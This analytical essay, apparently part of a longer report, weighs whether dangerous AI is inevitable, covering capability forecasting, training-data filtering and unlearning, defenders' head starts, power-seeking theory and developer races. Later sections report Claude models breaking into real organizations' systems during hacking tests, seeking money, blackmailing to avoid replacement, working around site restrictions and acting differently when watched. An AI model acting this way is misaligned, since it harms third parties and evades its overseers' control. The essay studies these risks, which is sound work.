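### Surprise and foresight

Even when a correlation is strong across many models, the next model can still surprise developers. Anderljung and colleagues call this the "unexpected capabilities problem". A model's overall performance, measured by how well it predicts text, tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, but particular skills can improve quite suddenly. Earlier language models, for example, improved suddenly at unscrambling words, a type of arithmetic with remainders, and answering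 questions in Farsi.

Some researchers doubt that these jumps are real, and the paper acknowledges the dispute. Both sides could be partly right. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 11% of the time. That rises to 35% if it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and to 82% at 98%. The success rate per step improves steadily, while the share of finished tasks goes from very low to quite high. The rate per step is better for forecasting. But a ten-step attack only works when every step does, so the danger can arrive suddenly even if the model improved gradually.

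Developers can also miss skills that a model already has. Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test a general-purpose model on every task it could be good at, and users find more skills after release. For instance, they discovered that simply asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems. Giving a model a search engine or training it further on specialist data can have a similar effect, even if the developer made no mistake in testing.

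Forecasters can still predict that some dangerous capability will arrive. If each of the nine capabilities on Shevlane and colleagues' list had an independent 20% chance of reaching a dangerous level in the next generation of models, the probability that at least one would do so is about 87%, even though a forecaster who named any particular one would probably be wrong. In reality the capabilities tend to rise together. That lowers the probability for a single generation, because they would more often all stay below a dangerous level, but it also means that several may reach one at the same time.

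Strong hacking skills were likewise foreseeable in 2025, but they arrived sooner than estimates of the trend suggested. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before Mythos Preview, which could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to. The Decoder reported that the institute estimated in November 2025 that these capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened that to 4.7 months. The first figure implies nearly a threefold increase in a year and the second nearly a sixfold one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

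This is why Anderljung and colleagues define the models they want to regulate as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities. In 2023 they thought that no existing model had such capabilities at the level that worried them, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. The policy makes sense if regulators can predict the general direction of progress but not the details. The drawback is that some harmless models will face the same precautions.

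### Leaving the knowledge out

Ren and Jin and their colleagues studied models that companies had trained in the usual way, on nearly all the data they could collect. Their correlations therefore do not show what happens when a developer deliberately leaves out hazardous material. Finding out requires training two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training data included it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They listed terms common in specialist papers related to biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a more careful version, a small language model reviewed the documents that the word list had caught and returned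 the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers used the biology questions from WMDP to measure the result, but first they had to fix the test, which was easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that hid the list of options from the model and scored each answer separately. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

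The filtered and unfiltered models had similar general ability but very different amounts of hazardous knowledge. Premise 3 therefore describes a pattern that Ren and colleagues found in how companies train models, rather than a law of nature. A company can break that pattern, at least for specialist facts in a small model.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the ignorance would last by training their filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what methods applied after training had withstood. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a hazardous topic comes up. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used only ordinary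 Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing data explains this resistance.

Even if the resistance is as strong as reported, it has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. They expect suitable data to be the larger obstacle, since even the fairly harmless WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce.

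Giving the filtered models the missing information was much easier than training it back into them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the models answered them well when they could see the summary. Circuit breaking helped because it stopped models from using the summary. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the summary. This matters more now that many AI systems routinely search the web.

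O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody who can find the passage can read it without a model's help, so the model adds little. That is fair for their questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. The reply is less convincing when the reader cannot understand the document. A filtered model with good general knowledge of biology might be able to explain it, and their test does not measure how well it could do so.

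In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data and kept the rest of each document. Filtering by whole document is crude because a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

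The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computing to match the filtered one. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on tests of biology and other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on larger models. It might not hold for a frontier model, though, since a sufficiently good reasoner may be able to work out from general principles what the filter removed.

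The choice of medicine also shows what "costly" means in premise 4. The experiment succeeded, but a general-purpose model that does no better than chance on medical exams would be hard to sell. Filters for real hazards would target a much smaller subject than medicine, but O'Brien and colleagues dropped one document in twelve to remove a narrow specialism, and some of those documents must have been useful.

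### Removing it afterwards

Most developers would prefer to train one model on everything and take out the dangerous parts later. This is called unlearning, and it usually involves brief extra training that makes the model worse at a chosen subject. It avoids the expense of training from scratch every time the list of hazards changes. However, unlearning may suppress the behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which reviews research on the inner workings of models.

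Ronchetti tested a method meant to make a model comply with fewer harmful requests while preserving its useful skills in the same field. The method first records which directions in the model's internal activity matter for harmless questions in that field, then allows changes only in the remaining directions. One model of about 4 billion parameters went from complying with 22.5% of harmful requests to 3.9%. Another of similar size went only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Both still answered all the matched harmless questions correctly.

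The success on the first model was also less complete than it looks. In a related test, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of direct requests, but to 15.8% of requests that followed a single example of legitimate scientific work. Before the treatment, the rate with the same example was 37.4%. A model that had really lost the skill should not recover it from one example of something else. Under retraining, ordinary unlearning lost half of its effect within 30 steps. Ronchetti's versions lasted through all 100 steps of the test, which was much shorter than the 10,000-step test in *Deep Ignorance*.

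Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with unlearning throughout training. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them in an unlearning step after every 50 ordinary steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Afterwards they measured how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. The table gives their results for models of about a billion parameters. The last two columns show how much worse each model was than the unfiltered model at recognizing correct answers.

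| Method | Medical text needed to undo it (millions of tokens) | Loss in medicine | Loss in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Removing medical tokens | 0.23 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning afterwards | 0.15 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Suppressing knowledge during training made it about twenty times as hard to recover as filtering out documents alone did, and it damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than two of the other methods did. Unlearning after training caused the largest loss of medical knowledge, yet it was almost as easy to undo as filtering. So a large drop in a test score is poor evidence that the knowledge is permanently gone.

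Even the best result, two million tokens, is only about 0.01% of the model's training text. It is also far below the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, but the two figures are not comparable because the papers used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once a model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model could, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to specialist questions.

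Companies have been more cautious in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new general-purpose model, says that its developers filtered out explicit content and unnecessary personal data, and leaves filters for specific harms to the future. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4.7, saying in a statement quoted by ITPro that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model more capable than Opus 4.6 overall and about the same at cyber tasks. If the effort caused this, it kept a dangerous skill from improving while useful ones did, a result premise 3 gives no reason to expect. But there is no version of Opus 4.7 trained without that effort to compare it with. The company also reported significant gains in reasoning about biological molecules, as The Decoder noted,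 so efforts to limit one dual-use field did not prevent progress in another.

Premise 4 is therefore much stronger for some capabilities than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge because it comes from a small part of the training data, and that it fails on tendencies such as writing abusive text, which require no particular knowledge. Flaw-finding and persuasion are skills rather than tendencies, but models learn them from code and conversation of every kind, so the dual-use argument holds up well for them too: there is no small set of documents to remove. For specialist biology, a developer willing to pay for filtering can probably keep much of the knowledge out of a model, though a user might still supply it in documents.

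### When defenders have the same skills

Even if removal fails and a model has a dangerous capability, the world may not become more dangerous, because defenders get the same skill. Anderljung and colleagues raise this possibility for software, provided that defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. This objection challenges the inference from a dangerous capability to greater risk, not the dual-use argument itself.

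The harm a capability does depends heavily on when defenders and attackers get it. Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws in a program that every hospital uses. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can exploit all 100 until the fixes arrive, and hospitals are worse off than when nobody knew about the flaws. If the program's maintainers get the model three months earlier, and the average hospital has installed 90 of the fixes by the time attackers get it, only 10 flaws are left. Hospitals may still be worse off than before, because anyone with the model can find those 10, but that number falls as they install the remaining fixes.

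Anthropic tried to create this kind of head start with its limited release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners in the effort, Project Glasswing. More than 40 other organizations also received access. The company provided $100 million worth of use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. ITPro reported that during testing the model had found critical flaws that people had overlooked for nearly three decades. Defenders have an advantage with flaws like these because a repair is permanent, so attackers have to look for another flaw.

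Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers have a comparable model. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the closed ones. A large technology company can fix many vulnerabilities in that time, but a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff may not install the fixes at all, and an attacker needs only one unpatched target.

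The objection is weaker in biology. Better models may well speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, but vaccinating people takes longer than updating computers, and some people will refuse. An attack could do its damage before the defence is ready, even if defenders have the better model. Filtering has also worked best in biology. A developer could reasonably keep specialist knowledge out of its general models and give it only to trusted users, for example through a restricted database, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest for closed models. In software it makes more sense to keep the skill and let defenders use it first. Neither approach does much about persuasion, because the skill isn't contained in a small set of documents and defenders can't send out a fix.

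## Whether systems that pursue goals are dangerous in themselves

In the dual-use argument, the hazard depends on a malicious or careless user. A model that can find flaws in hospital software, for example, does nothing with that skill until somebody gives it a task. A second argument for inevitability is that the danger comes from agency, meaning a system's pursuit of goals. On this view, a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help it achieve that goal.

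Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts a nuclear accident with a capable agent that has the wrong objective. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread and can't outthink the people cleaning it up. The agent would work against the people who wanted to stop it.

### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to another end. One person wants to open a bakery and another wants to sail round the world, but both need money and both need to stay alive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly argues that an agent's circumstances can make power sensible to acquire, even if the agent does not want it for its own sake. For an AI system, commonly suggested instrumental goals are money, computing power, staying in operation and keeping its present goals. The last is included because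 a system that someone retrains to want something else will stop pursuing its original goals.

A toy example shows why the same means are useful for so many different goals. Suppose a system could bring about ten final outcomes. Only one of them can happen if its operator switches it off today, but it can still choose among the other nine if it keeps running. If we pick its favourite outcome at random, it has a reason to keep running nine times out of ten.

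Researchers have proved theorems along these lines. Matteucci and colleagues cite them as showing that power-seeking arises naturally in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. But developers don't pick goals at random. If they train a system to accept shutdown, they may get the one goal in ten that allows it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the use of such theorems to support the fear that artificial agents will disempower humanity. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that advanced systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways if certain assumptions hold.

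An instrumental reason can also be too weak to matter. A system that books restaurant tables has almost no use for a million dollars, and trying to get it would only delay the booking. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that a system with an unintended goal is not necessarily a problem as long as people can stop it. The argument is therefore strongest for very capable systems working on very large tasks.

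### From hard science to unintended goals

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, begin by asking what properties a system would need to cure cancer or do something on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce an atomic bomb. They accept that a system for writing simple code can be both useful and safe.

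Their argument begins with the way people specify such a task. You can tell somebody how to bake a cake by listing every step, or you can just ask for a cake and let them work out the steps. Nobody can list the steps for curing cancer, so the only possible instruction describes the outcome. Barnett and Gillen express this with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much learning one thing tells you about another. Let *a* be the system's early actions, *s* the later state of the world, and *g* whether the system achieved its goal. A goal is about outcomes if

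I(a; g | s) ≈ 0.

If a system's goal is to cure a patient's cancer, then once you know the patient is free of cancer, you can judge whether the system succeeded with almost no further information about what it did. To judge whether it obeyed a constraint such as "never lie to a patient", you have to look at what it did, and the patient's later health is irrelevant. Most real tasks combine goals and constraints.

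A system working towards an outcome will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. There are too many to store a solution to each in advance, so the system has to work out solutions as it goes. Barnett and Gillen infer that a system that has got past a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal will probably get past the next one of a similar kind. Some of those obstacles may be rules that people put there on purpose. Simple rules are easy to get around. For example, a system banned from making false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true ones to make.

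The next step in the argument is that a system carrying out a project like the Manhattan Project would have to learn as it worked. Scientists on that project invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations, so nobody could have taught those methods to a system beforehand. To decide what the system learns, a human supervisor would need to understand the problem about as well as the system does. A supervisor who merely approves whatever it asks to learn is not directing it. So the system that finishes the project will differ from the one its developers tested.

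Finally, Barnett and Gillen argue that training on behaviour specifies goals very imprecisely. Developers run a model, score what it does and adjust it, and several different sets of goals can produce the same good scores. They give examples:

- A puzzle-solving system loses reward whenever it tampers with the program that checks its answers. It might come to regard tampering as off limits, or it might acquire the false belief that tampering never works. The two look identical until it discovers that the belief is false.
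- A system that developers train to make money legally might learn to make money, plus a separate reflex against anything that looks like theft. Later it could hire somebody else to do the stealing.
- A system that runs a factory benefits from influence over the employees, and might come to value the influence for itself.

A system that understands its training could also behave well on purpose, so that nobody changes its goals.

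The claim about training is a convincing warning that good behaviour does not prove good goals, but it is weaker as a prediction. Many goals may fit the training data, but that doesn't tell us how probable the bad ones are, because training favours some solutions over others. Barnett and Gillen acknowledge this when they say that simpler goals are more likely to come out right. A system's goal might also refer to an idea that it keeps refining, partly from people's corrections, so further learning could bring that idea closer to what the developers meant.

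They do not claim that danger is strictly inevitable either. They think a powerful, aligned AI is possible but unlikely with current methods, and say that mistakes in their report could plausibly change its conclusions dramatically.

They cite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of the scale of work they have in mind, but that example now fits their argument less well. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a more famous problem, and the systems involved are not known to have tried to take control of anything. Perhaps mathematics depends less than medicine on pursuing real-world outcomes, since a proof needs no laboratory, patients or suppliers.

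### Games and the world outside them

Critics of the argument often point to chess programs, which pursue a goal and overcome each new obstacle an opponent creates, but never try to stop their owners from unplugging the computer. Their search covers only moves on the board. A commenter on *Where are the red lines for AI* makes a similar point about MuZero, a game-playing program that has no concept of itself as an AI playing a game.

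*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) distinguishes between simulated, mediated and physical environments. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people, and in a physical one it acts on objects directly. Critics hope that scientific research can be more like a simulated environment. Developers could reward a system for insights that reviewers judge sound, and never for what happens when people use them.

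This might well work for mathematics. It is harder for cancer research, because the system would need information about laboratories and patients, and its advice would influence what people do. But even in pure mathematics, a system could find a proof faster with more processors. If it had information about them and a way to get them, its mathematical goal would give it a reason to act in the world. The chess program is harmless largely because it lacks such information and access.

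Security tests in 2026 provided evidence on this point. Researchers test models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Like chess, these games have a definite way to win. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models playing such games gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

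In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a service it needed for its next step. Getting money was an instrumental goal, though on a much smaller scale than those in the theoretical literature. The model was trying to win the game, and the quickest way to do that happened to involve using other people's computers.

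The chess reply is therefore right about chess programs, but it gives little reassurance about general-purpose models, which know much about the world outside any game. Operators have to limit what these models can reach. Anthropic believes that these incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But much useful work requires outside access, and cutting a system off is impractical for that work.

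The incidents are also relevant to Barnett and Gillen's puzzle-solver. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic's researchers edited this evidence and reran the model from various points in the incident. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The convenient belief that it was in a simulation seems to have let the model carry on without openly rejecting a rule against harm, as false beliefs do in the puzzle example. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

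Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise authorized the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it, the model attacked much less often. It apparently had a working constraint against unauthorized attacks but failed to check whether the constraint applied.

### Which systems count as dangerous

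If chess programs pursue goals harmlessly, a definition of dangerous systems has to include more than the pursuit of goals. Matteucci and colleagues use "Property X" for a set of characteristics that includes agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and strategic awareness, meaning an understanding of power and of how to influence outcomes. In 2023 they rated several well-known systems for Property X.

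| System | Property X | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None/low | No agency or long-term planning; narrow use |
| Facial recognition | None/low | No agency or strategic planning; might model emotions |
| Tesla's self-driving software | None/low | Short-term planning in a narrow domain; might model other road users |
| A simulated, evolving worm | Low | Plans as an agent, with very limited awareness in a restricted domain |
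| ChatGPT | Low/medium | No agency or strategic planning; might model users' preferences |
| CICERO, which plays the board game Diplomacy | Medium | Plans as an agent and strategically, in a restricted domain |
| Gato | High | Plans as an agent, with strategic awareness within each of many domains |

The top rating is odd because Gato was no threat to anybody. This 2022 Google DeepMind model could play video games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did many of these things only moderately well.

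Matteucci and colleagues have an answer, because they attribute the danger to the combination of Property X and high capability. They would use signs of capability, such as the amount of computing used in training, to decide which systems to examine for Property X. Gato was weak, so they would probably never examine it. But the rating itself is still doubtful, because knowing how to win a video game is very different from knowing that an operator can switch you off. Matteucci and colleagues expect experts to agree closely on such ratings without having tested this, and they concede that nobody can measure Property X directly. The ChatGPT rating also describes the product as it was in 2023, before companies turned chat models into agents that carry out long tasks.

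Carlsmith's definition is stricter and handles Gato better. A system has to meet all of these conditions:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power when done very well, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
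- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power over people and the real world would lead to.

Gato does not meet the criterion for capability or, as far as anyone can tell, the one for awareness. A superhuman chess program also meets neither, since winning at chess confers little power.

Meeting the conditions does not make a system dangerous by definition. Carlsmith's argument also requires that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, that some will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage, and that this power-seeking will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to over 10% in 2022. Someone can find each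 premise plausible and still think the catastrophe unlikely, because the probabilities multiply. Six premises with a 60% chance each, given the ones before, have about a 5% chance of all being true.

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), in the journal *AI and Ethics*, objects to a different criterion, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The paper argues that the typical concept of AGI leaves out how other agents affect a system's abilities and behavior. It proposes "power-intelligence" instead, a measure of an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. It calls an AI dangerous if the system combines high power-intelligence with relationships that might give it an incentive to harm others. The relationships it examines include competition, dependence and complementarity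 (where each side has something the other lacks).

Suppose a very capable system relies on human technicians to keep its servers running, so harming them would defeat its own goals. If robots later take over the maintenance, the system loses that reason not to harm the technicians, even though its general intelligence hasn't changed. A definition of "dangerous" based on AGI wouldn't capture this change. The drawback of taking such dependence into account is that an assessor can't find the danger by examining the system alone, and an assessment could go out of date whenever the surrounding agents change.

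All of these definitions are meant for systems that cause harm through their own pursuit of goals. A system that meets none of them can still be dangerous if a person, such as a terrorist, supplies the missing planning and awareness.

### Designs without goals of their own

If agency is the problem, developers could try to build useful systems without it. Matteucci and colleagues describe one such proposal, the researcher Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services. A research institute trying to cure cancer would use many narrower systems, perhaps one to predict protein structures and another to write code for analysing trials, instead of giving the whole task to one system. A heavily automated development process would create new services as people needed them.

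Matteucci and colleagues admit that the development process would have more of Property X than its products, though it would be at least one step removed from the outside world. It could still affect the world through every service it built. Services that are harmless separately can also be dangerous when connected. An institute that had to pass results between twenty services would be tempted to add a program that coordinated them towards a goal, which would make the combined system an agent again.

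The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a more radical design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. It would form theories from observations and answer questions with probabilities. They define a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They argue that a system that learns only to predict need not have such a preference.

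Their example is a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. Suppose 10% of scans of a certain kind show a tumour. Under the usual scoring rule, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the classifier scores best by reporting the true figure of 10%. Now suppose its developers count tumours double. If *p* is the true probability, the best report becomes

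2p / (1 + p),

which is about 18%. The classifier now leans towards one answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence. Bengio and colleagues would say that it has a preference. That may be a sensible choice in a hospital, where a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, but somebody chose it, and the data alone would not have produced it.

A pure predictor would have no goal of staying switched on, but a programmer could make it part of an agent with a short loop that asks it which action is most likely to achieve an outcome, carries out that action, reports the result and asks again. The predictor still has no preferences, but the whole system pursues an outcome. If the outcome is ambitious, the predictor's honest answers may include acquiring money or avoiding interference, because those steps work. The design therefore makes the model safer in this respect but doesn't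 determine what the surrounding system will do. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's proposed action would cause harm. This is probably more realistic than expecting everyone to give up agents.

It is less clear how much usefulness these designs would sacrifice. Matteucci and colleagues expect that tools low in Property X could speed up any task on which people have already made progress together, including drug discovery and fusion power. They think restrictions would matter most in long-term strategic planning, military operations in hostile environments and autonomous scientific discovery. Barnett and Gillen stress the loss to science. They consider AI that speeds research up thirtyfold, which would mean doing about 97% of the work. If human decisions took up 10% of the original time, no AI could speed the project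 up more than tenfold. That would still be a remarkable gain, and it leaves plenty of room for useful AI that people direct. But supervision would be a serious drawback for people who want the very fastest research, especially if their competitors do without it.

### Whether propensity follows capability

The argument from agency would be much stronger if more capable models were more inclined to break rules. Tests in 2025 seemed to support it. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios in a simulated company, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

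Anthropic later traced this apparent attempt to stay in operation to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and said that newer models no longer behaved this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If the explanation is right, the models were imitating fictional AIs and had not worked out for themselves that survival was useful, which weakens the tests as evidence for instrumental goals. But the explanation fits Barnett and Gillen's warning about training well, since the developers would have trained in a tendency they never intended.

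Misconduct outside simulations continued in a milder form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude submitted forms on real websites when it should not have, or worked around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier security incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

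Newer models have done better in tests. When Anthropic recreated elements of the security incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one exercise, compared with about 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models were also less likely to explain away awkward evidence. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training led to these improvements.

Mythos 5.1 came after Mythos 5, yet it took the harmful action less than half as often. Propensity therefore does not have to rise from one model to the next, at least when a developer works to reduce it. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Anthropic considers Mythos 5 an outlier for this kind of misconduct, and the company still calls the newer models' rates concerning. A lower rate also does not necessarily mean less harm. If Mythos 5 encountered 1,000 such situations, it would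 take the harmful action in about 800 of them. A successor that encountered 20,000 would take it in about 6,000, and greater skill could make each action more harmful.

The improvement is harder to interpret if models suspect they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could score just as well as one that always behaves well. Mythos 5 did adjust its answers to its audience, and was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see them. Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. In the recreated security incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

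Records of models' past activity partly avoid this problem, since not all of that activity took place in tests. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations, and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. This suggests serious lapses are rare. But only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, so in most cases the model may have been unable to reach the internet.

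## Whether someone will build a dangerous system even if it can be avoided

Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in the recreated security incidents, so a developer that is careful enough can probably avoid building at least some dangerous systems. This is consistent with the argument from competition, which is that many companies and governments are developing AI, and only one of them has to be careless or overconfident for someone to build a dangerous system.

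Suppose ten developers are able to build a dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of doing so in any given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. That leaves a chance of about 40% that at least one of them builds it. Over five years the chance is about 92%. In general, if there are N independent opportunities and each has probability p,

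P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Ten developers over five years make 50 opportunities. If p stays the same, the result approaches 100% as N grows, however small p is.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the same formula to show that a harmful initiative can go ahead without anyone having bad motives. In their model, everyone wants what is best for the world and honestly estimates whether the initiative would help. Each estimate contains a random error, so the person with the most optimistic estimate may go ahead even if the initiative is harmful. If it is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, a single person has a 16% chance of mistakenly going ahead. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. One of their historical examples is the introduction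 of rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done but only one needed to. Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two there in 1859, thinking they could do little harm.

AI developers also have selfish reasons to go ahead. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes AI development as a race in which the winner may gain vast rewards while everyone shares the risk. For example, a system might earn its developer $10 billion and cause $50 billion of expected harm, of which only $1 billion falls on the developer. The developer would gain from building it even though the world as a whole would lose. If the developer thinks a rival will build the system anyway, even the $1 billion is no reason to hold back, because the developer will suffer that harm either way.

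### When developers' choices are linked

The 40% figure assumes that developers decide independently, but they don't, because they watch each other closely and work under some of the same laws. The table shows how much this could matter, again starting from the invented 5%.

| Situation | Chance of at least one dangerous system in a year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers decide independently | 40% | 92% |
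| One of the ten stops completely | 37% | 90% |
| All ten always make the same choice | 5% | 23% |
| The ten share a norm that collapses one year in ten | 19% | 64% |
| Regulation cuts each developer's chance to 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| The same regulation misses one developer, who stays at 5% | 9% | 38% |

Under the shared norm, each developer has a 1% chance of building the system in a normal year and a 41% chance in a year when the norm collapses, which still averages 5%. A dangerous system is much less likely to appear in any given year than if the developers were independent. But the average number of dangerous systems is the same, one every two years, because about four developers build one at once when the norm collapses.

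Linking the companies' choices helps only if the basis they share for those choices is reliable. If all ten companies rely on the same flawed safety test, they may all approve a dangerous model in the same month.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made in November 2026. Each company would adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross the next one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but points out that loss doesn't account for the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make its models a good deal more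 capable while staying within a limit based on loss alone.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers share their data and reasoning, or that each demand stronger evidence before acting. In a version of their model where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people could each act, each should go ahead only when their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. They can follow this rule without speaking to each other, but they need to know roughly how many others could act.

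Small chances of refusal can also add up to a large chance that an agreement fails. If a treaty needs ten signatures and each country has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing.

### Why the number of developers grows

The number of organizations that can build a system with a given capability also tends to rise, because the cost falls. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

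Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better algorithms reduce the computing needed for general-purpose models. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here *k* is how much extra computing helps, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, and the average estimate of *k* was 0.168. The computing needed to reach a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

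exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

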